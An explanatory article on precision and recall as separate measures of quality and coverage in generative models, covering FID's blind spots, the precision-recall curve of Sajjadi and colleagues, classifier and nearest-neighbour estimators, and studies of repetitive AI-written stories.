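# Precision and recall as measures of quality and coverage in AI-generated content

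## Why one score cannot separate quality from coverage

Precision and recall are two scores for generative models, the programs that produce images, text, video and other content. Both compare a model's outputs with a reference, usually a collection of examples of what the model ought to produce. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that fall within the range of the reference. It is used to measure quality, or how well individual outputs meet the standard that matters for their use. Recall is the share of the reference that the model can produce. It is used to measure coverage, or how much of the range of acceptable outputs the model can produce. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues proposed using the two scores for deep generative models, which researchers at the time compared by a single number.

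### Outputs as draws from a distribution

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible output, and each run draws one output at random according to those probabilities. The full set of probabilities is a distribution, and one draw from it is a sample. A chatbot that answers the request "write a story" a thousand times produces a thousand samples from its distribution over stories. The model distribution, written Q, is defined for fixed prompts and settings, so a new prompt means a new Q.

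Researchers judge Q against the reference distribution, P. For a face generator, P might be the distribution of portrait photographs that people take. Nobody can write that distribution down, so researchers use a set of examples from it. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs that have more than zero probability under it. If a generator of handwritten digits can never draw a seven, sevens are outside its support.

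Researchers rarely compare raw images or text, because two photographs of the same dog on different lawns may not share a single pixel. Instead, they use a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items lie close together. The two dog photographs get similar embeddings, and a photograph of a lorry gets a very different one.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Given the first half of a recipe, a model at this stage will continue with the second half. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or problem solver, for instance by reinforcing the answers that human raters prefer. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the model favours the most likely words when it draws them at random during use. A temperature of 1 leaves the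 model's probabilities unchanged. If the model gives one name for a character a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33.

### Poor outputs and missing outputs

A writer with an excellent style who always told the same story would have a fault that readers noticed only after reading several of the stories. A writer who attempted every genre and wrote badly in all of them would have a different fault, needing a different remedy. A publisher who knew only that both writers fell some distance short of good literature could not advise either.

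Language models can behave like the writer with one story. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four current models five plain prompts a thousand times each. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, and a character named Elias in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so published fiction does not explain the habit. Repetition in the training data does not explain it either. For one of the models, OLMo 3, whose training data are public, only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained any of the 11 words. That share did rise from stage to stage of post-training, from 3.0% in the first to 10.9% in the last. The rise is consistent with the suspicion that post-training narrows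 the model distribution, but Hamilton and Mimno leave the cause open.

A fault of this kind does not show in any single output. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of 1.1 million poems from 16 models, notes that text can look fresh to each user and still repeat itself at scale. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories people had written for 44 prompts on an online fiction forum with stories ten models wrote for the same prompts. For each story, they judged which of two others had the closer narrative, mostly using automatic methods that agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time. When the story came from one of the larger models and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate usually won 80% to 90% of the comparisons. When the story and one candidate both came from people, the human candidate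 won only 30.8%, so a person's story tended to be closer to a model's than to another person's. The strongest models had settled on a sort of average story, which was close to each human story but lacked the variety of the human stories as a group.

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 helped a small OLMo model that had gone through only the first stage of post-training, cutting the rate at which its own stories won from 99.2% to 76.9%. The same change made little difference for versions of the model that had gone through later stages.

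Judging how serious the similarity between models' answers is requires a point of comparison. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity of the answers' embeddings exceeded 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to one prompt will look alike simply because they share a topic and a format. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected did so two to three times as often, so topic and format do not explain all of the similarity, but without human answers to the same prompts nobody can say how much of it is a fault of the models. The objection seems to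 me to hold for measurement in general, because answers can lack variety only relative to a reference, the range that ought to be there.

Researchers who study image generators have their own names for departures from that range. A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates, such as the sevens in a collection of digits. Mode dropping is failing to produce a kind of output that the reference contains, as when a digit generator never draws a seven. Mode inventing is producing a kind that the reference does not contain, as when the same generator sometimes draws the letter K. Many authors also use the term mode collapse, which means that a generator puts nearly all its probability on a few modes.

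### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The single number that Sajjadi and colleagues wanted to replace is still the standard for images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it as the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. The procedure starts by passing the reference images, and 50,000 generated ones, through Inception, a network that had learned to classify photographs. Each image becomes an embedding of 2,048 numbers. For each of the two sets one then computes the mean embedding, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each of the 2,048 numbers varies and which of them vary together. FID treats each set as if it were a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud of points) with that mean and covariance, and measures how far apart the two clouds are:

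$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows as the centres of the clouds move apart, and the second grows as their shapes and sizes become more different. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and it is zero when the means and covariances agree.

If the embedding is one number instead of 2,048, the formula simplifies to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², where σ is the standard deviation, or spread. Suppose the reference has mean 0 and spread 2. A model with mean 0 and spread 1 produces too narrow a range and scores 1. A model with mean 0 and spread 3 produces outputs beyond the reference and also scores 1. So does a model with the right spread but a mean that is off by one unit. All three get the same score because squaring removes the sign of each difference,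 and adding the squares hides whether the difference was in the mean or the spread.

The full formula has the same property. Chen (2026) points out in *What FID Hides* that FID does not change when the reference and generated sets are swapped. Swapping them turns a model that covers half of the reference set into one with half of its outputs outside that set. Any symmetric distance must therefore give both models the same score.

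Chen exposed a second weakness, which comes from reducing each cloud to a mean and a covariance. He adjusted 512 images of random noise until their mean and covariance in the Inception embedding matched those of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The adjusted images still looked like noise but scored 24.7, while real ImageNet photographs he had held back scored 58.6. Both scores are high because 512 images is a small sample, but the real photographs should have scored lower than the noise.

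The problem also appears, in milder form, in ordinary use. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from noise and remove it in steps, and more steps generally give better single images. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, varied the number of steps and compared the results with six reference sets. As the images improved, FID improved against two sets of faces but got worse against broad collections of everyday scenes. Precision explained 95% to 99% of the variation in FID on the faces, while on Flickr30K, one of the broad collections, recall explained 85% and precision 31%. These figures come from only eight settings of one generator, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. They suggest, though, that changing the reference set can turn FID from mostly a measure of quality into mostly a measure of coverage, and that a reader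 could not detect the change from the score alone.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) found that two thirds of the deterioration on COCO, another of the broad collections, lay along a single direction in the embedding, which ran from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple subject. With more steps, the generator's images improved in quality but became even less like COCO's cluttered scenes.

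FID is no longer informative for the top-ranked generators. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report that real ImageNet photographs from outside the training set score 1.68, while a generator they trained scores 0.72. By FID, the generator's images are closer to the reference than real photographs are, but the outputs of the best generators are still easy to tell from real photographs.

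### Two generators with the same score

Sajjadi and colleagues first demonstrated this confusion with real images, so they knew exactly what was wrong with each set. They used five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, as the reference, and scored sets containing one to ten classes against it. A set with four classes, missing one from the reference, got about the same FID as a set with six, which included one class that was not in the reference.

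They then compared two generative adversarial networks (GANs) trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In a GAN, one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Both GANs had an FID of 49, but one produced clean images of only some of the ten digits, while the other produced poor images of all ten.

To check this impression, Sajjadi and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise digits and ran it on each model's output. The counts confirmed that the first model left out some digits, while the second spread its output more evenly. The classifier's average confidence was 96.7% for the first model and 88.6% for the second. Confidence is only a rough measure of quality, because a classifier can be confident about a badly drawn digit, but here it matches how the images look. Someone who wants a few good-looking digits should use the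 first model, and someone who needs training data for a postcode reader should use the second, but neither could tell this from FID.

Reporting precision and recall separately can show whether a gain is in quality or coverage, even when the gap is small. *Random-Bridges as Stochastic Transports for Generative Models* (2025) compares a new image generator with an established method and finds that the new one has a better FID when both have little computing time. Its precision was about the same (0.606 against 0.617), but its recall was higher (0.530 against 0.490). The gain was therefore in coverage, though a reader who saw only the FID might well have attributed it to sharper images.

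### When nobody can supply the reference

The digit experiment works because nobody disputes the reference. There are ten digits, MNIST has thousands of examples of each, and anyone can see when sevens are missing. Much of what people now ask of AI systems has no such undisputed reference. Jiang and colleagues sorted real requests to a chatbot and counted 26,070 that allowed many acceptable answers and 8,817 that did not. One can collect human-written essays on a given theme, but a good essay may resemble none of them.

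The problem is worse for longer tasks. An AI agent that chooses tools over dozens of steps can often succeed by several routes, and *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) warns that matching its steps against one reference route may underestimate its success. Collecting more routes takes a lot of work, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that good reference solutions become harder to obtain as tasks grow longer and more realistic. For open-ended research reports, *QUEST* (2026), a project for training research agents, compares each report with a synthetic one and grades it on qualities such as insight and readability. This may show which of two reports is better, but measuring recall also requires knowing how many other good reports were possible, which the comparison doesn't show.

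Precision and recall separate quality from coverage by measuring both against the same reference. It is unclear whether they can still do this when nobody can say what the reference should be, as with essays, research ideas or long agent tasks.

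## Precision and recall between two distributions

In their simplest form, precision and recall depend on which outputs each distribution can produce. Precision is the probability that an output drawn from the model lies in the support of the reference. Recall is the probability that an output drawn from the reference lies in the support of the model:

$$\text{precision} = Q(\mathrm{supp}\,P), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\mathrm{supp}\,Q)$$

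*Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, defines both terms this way. The names "support precision" and "support recall" distinguish them from a more informative version that also compares probabilities.

Suppose every answer to some question, such as how to remove a stripped screw, belongs to one of five kinds, A to E. The reference P is the distribution of people's answers, and Q is the distribution of a chatbot's answers.

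| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, P | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model, Q | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

People give answers A to D, and the chatbot gives A, B and E. The probability that the chatbot gives one of the people's answers is 0.6 + 0.2, so its support precision is 0.8. The probability that a person gives one of the chatbot's answers is 0.4 + 0.3, so its support recall is 0.7. The chatbot loses precision by giving E, which people never give, and loses recall by never giving C or D.

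Both scores are shares of probability. Some descriptions are looser. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), for example, defines precision as the proportion of the model's support that lies in the support of the reference. Taken literally, that means counting kinds of answer. The chatbot's precision would be 0.67, because two of its three kinds are in the reference, and its recall would be 0.5, because it gives two of people's four kinds. A kind of answer that the chatbot gave once in a million times would count as much as its most common one.

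### Other uses of the two words

Researchers borrowed the terms "precision" and "recall" from the evaluation of classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. For a classifier that labels items positive or negative, precision is the share of its positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of the truly positive items that it finds. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on detecting spoken keywords, gives the example of a classifier that labels every item positive when 90% of them are. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 90%. Unlike the items in that example, a generated picture has no true label, and whether it counts towards precision depends on the reference distribution.

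Precision and recall can also be used to compare two individual texts. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares a machine translation with a human one by turning every word of both into an embedding. To compute precision, it matches each word in the machine translation with the most similar word in the human translation and averages the similarities. To compute recall, it matches each word in the human translation with the most similar word in the machine translation. Matching by similarity gives credit to paraphrases such as "consumers prefer imported cars" for "people like foreign cars".

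A third use of precision and recall is to check the facts in one long answer. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) split an answer into separate claims. Factual precision is the share of these claims that the retrieved evidence supports, and factual recall is the share of the relevant facts in the evidence that the answer contains. On a varied set of prompts, the older model GPT-4o-mini scored 33.4% for precision and 7.2% for recall, so its answers left out most of the relevant facts in the evidence.

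None of these scores measures whether a model repeats itself. A model that gave everyone who asked the same accurate and complete biography of Marie Curie, word for word, could have perfect factual precision and recall, but its recall measured against the distribution of biographies that people write would be close to zero.

### What the supports leave out

A second chatbot might give answer A 97% of the time and B, C and D 1% of the time each. It would give every kind of answer that people give and no others, so its support precision and support recall would both be 1. It would score higher than the first chatbot, which has 0.8 and 0.7, even though it would give nearly everyone the same answer. As Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, both scores can be 1 for entirely different distributions if they have the same support.

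This happens easily with continuous distributions. A Gaussian gives some probability to every region of space, so two Gaussians have perfect support precision and recall however far apart their centres are. Sykes and colleagues also describe a reference of white noise and a model that produces one picture of a dog with slight random variations. White noise could in principle produce any of these pictures, so the model's support precision is 1, though none of its outputs looks like typical noise.

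Language models have the same problem. Unless its settings cut off unlikely words, a language model gives every possible next word a probability above zero. Its support then includes every text, so its support recall is 1 for any reference and provides no information about the model.

### The precision-recall curve

When P and Q give different probabilities to the same output, it is unclear which score should suffer. The first chatbot gives A with probability 0.6, while people give it with probability 0.4. One could say that the chatbot produces too much of A, which is a loss of precision, or that A crowds out other answers, which is a loss of recall. Sajjadi and colleagues resolved this by reporting all the ways of dividing the blame. They split each distribution into a part that both share and a remainder:

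$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here μ is the common part, ν_P is what the model misses, and ν_Q is what it produces in excess. Each is a distribution, so its probabilities add up to 1. If such a split exists, the model has precision α at recall β.

For the first chatbot, one possible μ gives A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Multiplying μ by 0.6 gives the part shared by both distributions, with probability 0.4 on A and 0.2 on B. The reference then has some of B and all of C and D left over, and the chatbot has some of A and all of E left over. The chatbot therefore has a precision of 0.6 at a recall of 0.6.

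Another μ gives A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, the same proportions in which the chatbot gives them. This μ accounts for everything the chatbot produces except E, so precision rises to 0.8. But recall is 0.53, the largest share of this μ that fits inside the reference, because a larger share would contain more of A than people produce.

There is no need to search through every possible μ. Sajjadi and colleagues proved that a single number, λ, is enough to trace the best attainable pairs:

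$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_x \min\big(\lambda P(x),\, Q(x)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

For each output x, one takes the smaller of λP(x) and Q(x), then adds these values over all outputs. In the example, only A and B contribute, because every other answer has probability zero in one of the distributions.

| λ | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Precision, α | Recall, β |
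|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

One can think of λ as a tolerance for repetition. The model can give an answer up to λ times as often as people do before the excess lowers its precision. At λ = 2, the chatbot could give A with probability up to 0.8, so all of its A answers count and only E lowers the score. Precision is then 0.8, which is the support precision, and a larger λ does not change it.

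A small λ instead makes the recall test lenient. An answer counts as fully covered if the model gives it at least λ times as often as people do. At λ = 0.5, the chatbot needs to give an answer only half as often as people do. A and B pass, C and D fail, and recall reaches 0.7, which is the support recall. The support scores are therefore the two ends of the curve, where differences in probability no longer matter.

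At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal one minus the total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.4. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any group of outputs. Here that group is B, C and D, which people produce with probability 0.6 and the chatbot with probability 0.2.

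The repetitive chatbot scores 0.43 at λ = 1, compared with 0.6 for the first chatbot. Its curve reaches a precision of 1 only when recall is 0.41 or less, and a recall of 1 only when precision is 0.03 or less.

An experiment in *CADMA* (2026), a paper that proposes a new measure of coverage, shows that this weakness affects measures in use. The reference consisted of seven equally large clusters of points. The experimenters gradually moved the generated points out of six of the clusters and into the seventh. The score was meant to fall steadily from 1 to 1/7, matching the value of the curve at λ = 1, whereas support recall would stay at 1 until the six clusters were empty. A common nearest-neighbour estimate of recall missed the target by 0.206 on average, and the new measure by 0.019. The new measure pairs each real point with at most one generated point, which is close to computing the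 overlap at λ = 1. Its small error is therefore unsurprising, and the common estimate's large error is more informative.

Sajjadi and colleagues also proved that the curve reaches a precision and recall of 1 at the same point only if P and Q are identical, and that it shrinks to zero only if they have no outputs in common. They proved too that swapping P and Q swaps the scores. If the chatbot were the reference and people were the model, precision would be 0.7 and recall 0.8, because answers that only the chatbot gives lower precision when it is the model and recall when it is the reference. They note that a symmetric measure such as FID gives the same score whether a model adds answers outside the reference or omits answers within it.

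Each point on a classifier's precision-recall curve corresponds to a threshold that the user can choose, whereas every point on the curve here describes the same model. A user therefore can't get a precision of 0.8 from the chatbot by choosing a different point on its curve. They would have to change the model or its settings, which would also produce a new curve.

### Summaries of the curve

A curve is awkward when one has hundreds of models to compare. Sajjadi and colleagues reduced each curve to two numbers, using a weighted average from the evaluation of classifiers:

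$$F_b = \frac{(1+b^2)\,\alpha\beta}{b^2\alpha + \beta}$$

With b = 8 the average depends mostly on recall, and with b = 1/8 mostly on precision. For each value of b, they took the highest average on the curve. They applied this method to 100 settings each of seven types of GAN and of variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images and rebuild them. On a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the autoencoders generally had lower precision or higher recall than the GANs. Researchers had long suspected this from the blurry but varied images that autoencoders produce.

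These two numbers share some of the weakness of the support scores. F₈ is 0.69 for the first chatbot and 0.70 for the one that outputs A 97% of the time. Sykes and colleagues explain that each score comes from a single point near one end of the curve, so it responds much more to dropped or invented outputs than to distorted probabilities. The area under the curve also includes the middle, and it ranks the first chatbot higher, at 0.52 against 0.47. But a curve and its mirror image have the same area, so the area can't be used to distinguish precision from recall.

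### Adding and removing classes

The test with the classes of CIFAR-10, in which FID could not tell a missing class from an extra one, shows what the curve adds. Because all ten classes are equally large and five of them form the reference, Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, could work out what the curves should be:

| Classes in the model's set | Highest precision | Highest recall |
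|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 |

The exact curves are rectangles, because the model's set and the reference contain their shared classes in the same proportions. To estimate the curves, Sajjadi and colleagues sorted the embeddings of all the pictures into 20 clusters and treated each cluster like one of the five kinds of answer. The curves for four and six classes differed clearly, because the set with four lost recall and the set with six lost precision. The total variation distance would have distinguished these two sets little better than FID, since at λ = 1 the exact scores are 0.80 for four classes and 0.83 for six.

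The test is easy because the missing and added classes are real photographs, so it includes nothing like a badly drawn picture. The two generators of digits with an FID of 49 are a more realistic case. Their curves cross at a recall of about 0.6. Below that, the generator with clean images of only some digits has higher precision, and above it, the generator with poor images of every digit does.

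The curve can also show differences within a class. Sajjadi and colleagues compared two generators that had both collapsed to producing only the digit 1. A digit classifier could not distinguish them, but the curve showed slightly higher recall for the generator whose 1s were sometimes tilted. The method can also be used on text. When they tested it with sentences on five topics, recall fell as they removed topics from the model's set.

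### The curve as a test of telling two sources apart

Simon and colleagues found another way to arrive at the same curve. Imagine that someone tosses a coin, draws an output from the reference or from the model accordingly, and shows it to a classifier that must name the source. The classifier can mistake a reference output for the model's, which happens at some rate e_P, or mistake a model output for one from the reference, at a rate e_Q. Precision is then the lowest weighted error that any classifier can achieve:

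$$\alpha(\lambda) = \min_{\text{classifiers}} \big(\lambda\, e_P + e_Q\big)$$

An error rate can measure quality because the more the two distributions overlap, the more mistakes even the best classifier must make. That classifier attributes an answer x to the reference whenever λP(x) is at least Q(x). For the first chatbot at λ = 1, it attributes A and E to the chatbot and B, C and D to people. It misclassifies the 0.4 of people's answers that are A and the 0.2 of the chatbot's answers that are B, which again gives 0.6. At λ = 2, mistakes about people's answers count twice as much, so the classifier attributes only E to the chatbot. It then misclassifies none of people's answers and 0.8 of the chatbot's.

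In practice P and Q are unknown, so this form has to be estimated with a classifier trained on samples, which will be worse than the best possible one. Simon and colleagues proved that a worse classifier can only make precision and recall look higher, so the estimated curve is an upper limit on the true one, apart from sampling noise. For example, a classifier that labeled every sample as reference would have e_P = 0 and e_Q = 1, and would give any model a perfect score at λ = 1.

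They repeated the CIFAR-10 test with trained classifiers, and the estimated curves lay slightly above the exact ones, as the theorem predicts. In another test, about 60% of the reference faces were women, while the model's set contained only women. The exact curve has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.6 and then drops sharply. The trained classifier reproduced the drop well, but clustering the faces blurred it, whatever the number of clusters.

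Sykes and colleagues later replaced the trained classifier with simpler rules that take less computation, such as a vote among the nearest samples. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) proves that the precision-recall curve can be converted into the ROC curve, the standard plot of a classifier's hits against its false alarms, and into the Lorenz curve, which economists use to measure income inequality. Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, developed a general family of such curves that does not require sorting the data into clusters.

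### Finding where the losses lie

The best classifier needs to know only how P(x) compares with Q(x) for the output in front of it. That ratio can also show which outputs are responsible for a low score. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, use a version that always lies between 0 and 2:

$$r(x) = \frac{2P(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}$$

A value of 1 means that the model produces an output exactly as often as the reference does. Values near 0 mark outputs that the model produces far too often or that never occur in the reference, and values near 2 mark outputs that the model produces far too rarely or never. In the example, the ratio is 0.8 for A, 1.2 for B, 2 for C and D, and 0 for E.

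Xu and colleagues trained a network to estimate this ratio for images from a GAN that draws digits. The ratios for each digit covered the whole range, so the GAN had not dropped any digit. But it drew too few ones and sixes, and too many rounded shapes that spread across the picture, such as fives and eights.

They also examined 160,000 celebrity faces from DDIM, a generator that starts from noise. The faces look realistic, but 159,719 of them had a lower ratio than any real photograph in the comparison. A classifier that used the lowest real ratio as its cut-off would classify every real photograph correctly and misclassify only 281 generated faces, so the generator's precision is below 0.2% by the formula of Simon and colleagues. Xu and colleagues still judge its coverage to be good, because the ratios of both sets range from near 0 to near 2. A range has the same weakness as a support,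 because a handful of images is enough to extend it.

We can infer little about how good the faces look from the extremely low precision. The network scored the same images it was trained on, so it may have memorised some of them. It also worked on raw pixels, and Sajjadi and colleagues had warned that a classifier can tell real from generated images by a barely visible flaw and so give a good model a low score. Simon and colleagues argued that even the best generators of the time left such flaws in every image, so the two distributions of raw images do not overlap and the exact curve shrinks to zero. They considered embeddings a "necessary evil" because embeddings direct the classifier to differences that matter for the task.

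Xu and colleagues chose raw pixels because, when they tried embeddings, the differences tended to disappear and the results depended heavily on which embedding they used. Their method found differences that a viewer would recognise. DDIM produced too many centred portraits with even lighting, plain backgrounds, and neutral or cheerful expressions. Among 40 labelled features, "5 o'clock shadow" was the one most strongly associated with the kinds of photograph that DDIM produced too rarely. Xu and colleagues took this to mean shadows cast by strong light, but the phrase normally means stubble, so the generator was probably producing too few unshaven men.

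### Outputs that are nearly the same

The curve treats two outputs as either identical or unrelated. If E were only a rewording of A, the first chatbot's support precision would still be 0.8, as though it had invented something new. Simon and colleagues suggested that optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, might avoid this. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, have since used it to define two scores for collections of text:

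$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

N is the average distance from the model's outputs to the nearest reference output. W is the average distance the model's outputs must move to also match the reference's probabilities. The constant κ is the average distance between two outputs drawn from the reference. Both scores are 1 when the distributions are identical.

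Suppose first that any two different kinds of answer are one unit apart. Then N is 0.2, because only E has to move to reach an answer that people give. W is 0.4 and κ is 0.7, and fidelity and diversity are both 0.75. Now suppose E is a rewording of A, only 0.1 units from it. Fidelity rises to 0.97, because nearly everything the chatbot says is close to something that people say. Diversity falls to 0.58, because the chatbot now gives effectively the same answer 80% of the time.

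## Estimating the overlap from samples

The chatbot's scores came from exact probabilities for five kinds of answer. For a photograph generator, researchers have only a sample from each distribution, and the two samples will hardly ever share an image. Counting exact matches would give every generator a precision and recall of zero. An estimator therefore needs a rule for when two different images are close enough to count as a match, and estimators differ mainly in that rule.

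### Clusters

The 20 clusters that Sajjadi and colleagues used amount to one such rule, under which two images overlap if their embeddings fall in the same cluster. If cluster x holds 8% of the reference images and 5% of the generated ones, then P(x) = 0.08 and Q(x) = 0.05.

With only 20 clusters for thousands of faces, a face with a distorted mouth can easily be grouped with normal ones, and the distortion then doesn't lower the model's scores. More clusters would separate the two, but a small cluster may by chance contain images from only one sample, which lowers the scores. K-means, the algorithm that forms the clusters, can also produce different clusters depending on where it starts.

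### Balls around each example

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, went back to the support scores, which they considered sufficient for separating quality from coverage. They embedded each image with VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. Around each reference embedding they drew a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference sample. All the balls together form the estimated support of the reference, and balls around the generated embeddings form that of the model:

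$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Big[y_j \in \bigcup_i B\big(x_i, r_k(x_i)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[x_i \in \bigcup_j B\big(y_j, r_k(y_j)\big)\Big]$$

Here x₁ to x_N are the reference embeddings and y₁ to y_M the generated ones. B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, and r_k is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same sample. **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the ball around at least one reference image, and recall is the share of reference images that fall in the ball around at least one generated image.

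Larger values of k enlarge the balls and raise both scores. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3, which usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1. They used 50,000 images from each distribution, the usual number for FID. Their method is still in use. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes it as the way to separate quality from coverage.

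### The truncation experiment

StyleGAN, a GAN that turns random inputs into faces, has a setting called truncation (ψ) that pulls each input towards the average. At ψ = 1 the generator uses its full range, and at ψ = 0 it draws practically the same face every time. Stronger truncation (lower ψ) generally gives cleaner faces with less variety.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues started at ψ = 0 and gradually raised it to restore the variety. Recall rose from zero and precision fell under their method, as they expected, but both rose under the clustering method. Their explanation is that truncation packs many generated images into a small region of the embedding, where they may form clusters that contain no real images. The clustering method then gives low precision for clean faces.

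They also compared four versions of StyleGAN. The clustering method gave the lowest precision to the most heavily truncated version, which produced excellent but similar faces. It gave the other three essentially perfect precision, even though nearly all the faces from one of them were visibly broken. The ball method gave that version a much lower precision.

Sykes and colleagues interpret the truncation result differently. They argue, as Djolonga and colleagues did before them, that precision should fall to zero at full truncation. A generator that always produces the same face puts all its probability on one image. A continuous distribution of photographs gives any single image zero probability, so the two distributions do not overlap, however good the face looks. When Sykes and colleagues repeated the experiment with a later version of StyleGAN, the ball method again gave high precision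 under strong truncation, while two other nearest-neighbour methods gave zero at ψ = 0.

This is partly a disagreement about what precision should mean. Someone who wants to know whether each face looks real will prefer the 2019 result, while someone who wants to compare the distributions has reason to prefer zero. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added to the confusion by using F₁⸝₈ as the clustering method's precision, as Sajjadi and colleagues recommended. A model with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01 has an F₁⸝₈ of only 0.40, so a heavily truncated generator can get a low "precision" because its recall is low. Neither the choice of definition nor the use of F₁⸝₈ justifies the near-perfect score for broken faces, which is the stronger evidence against 20 clusters.

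The ball method also found gaps in coverage that FID did not detect. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli, though its FID for both was quite good. Pictures of lemons differ so little from one another that a model can miss most of the variation and still be close to the reference on average.

### How one outlier inflates the support

Each example's ball extends to its k-th nearest neighbour, so an isolated example gets a very large ball. Suppose each embedding is a single number, k is 2, and the reference sample consists of 1, 2, 3, 4 and an outlier at 14. The first four examples have balls of radius 1 or 2. The second-nearest neighbour of 14 is 3, so the ball around 14 has a radius of 11 and stretches from 3 to 25.

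Now suppose a model produces 8, 11, 17, 20 and 23. Each is at least 3 units from every reference example, but all five fall in the oddity's ball, so precision is 1. Recall is also 1, because the generated 8 is rather isolated too, and its ball, which runs from −1 to 17, contains the whole reference sample.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements, Density and Coverage:

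$$\text{Density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y_j \in B(x_i, r_k(x_i))\big], \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } y_j \in B(x_i, r_k(x_i))\big]$$

Density is the average number of reference balls that each generated output falls in, divided by k. An output in a crowded region falls in many balls, while an output near an oddity may fall in only one. In the example, each output falls in one ball and k is 2, so Density is 0.5. Coverage is the share of reference balls that contain at least one generated output. Only the oddity's ball contains any, so Coverage is 0.2. Coverage doesn't use balls around generated outputs, which tend to include more outliers than real data do.

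These scores also have known values when the two distributions are identical. Density is 1 on average. For Coverage, suppose we rank all the other examples, real and generated, by their distance from one reference example. If the samples are large and of equal size, each place in the ranking is equally likely to go to a real or a generated example. The reference example is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which has a probability of 1/2^k. With k = 5, Coverage is therefore about 0.97, whatever the data. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 and samples of 10,000 for this reason, and pointed out that nobody had given a comparable reason for k = 3 and samples of 50,000.

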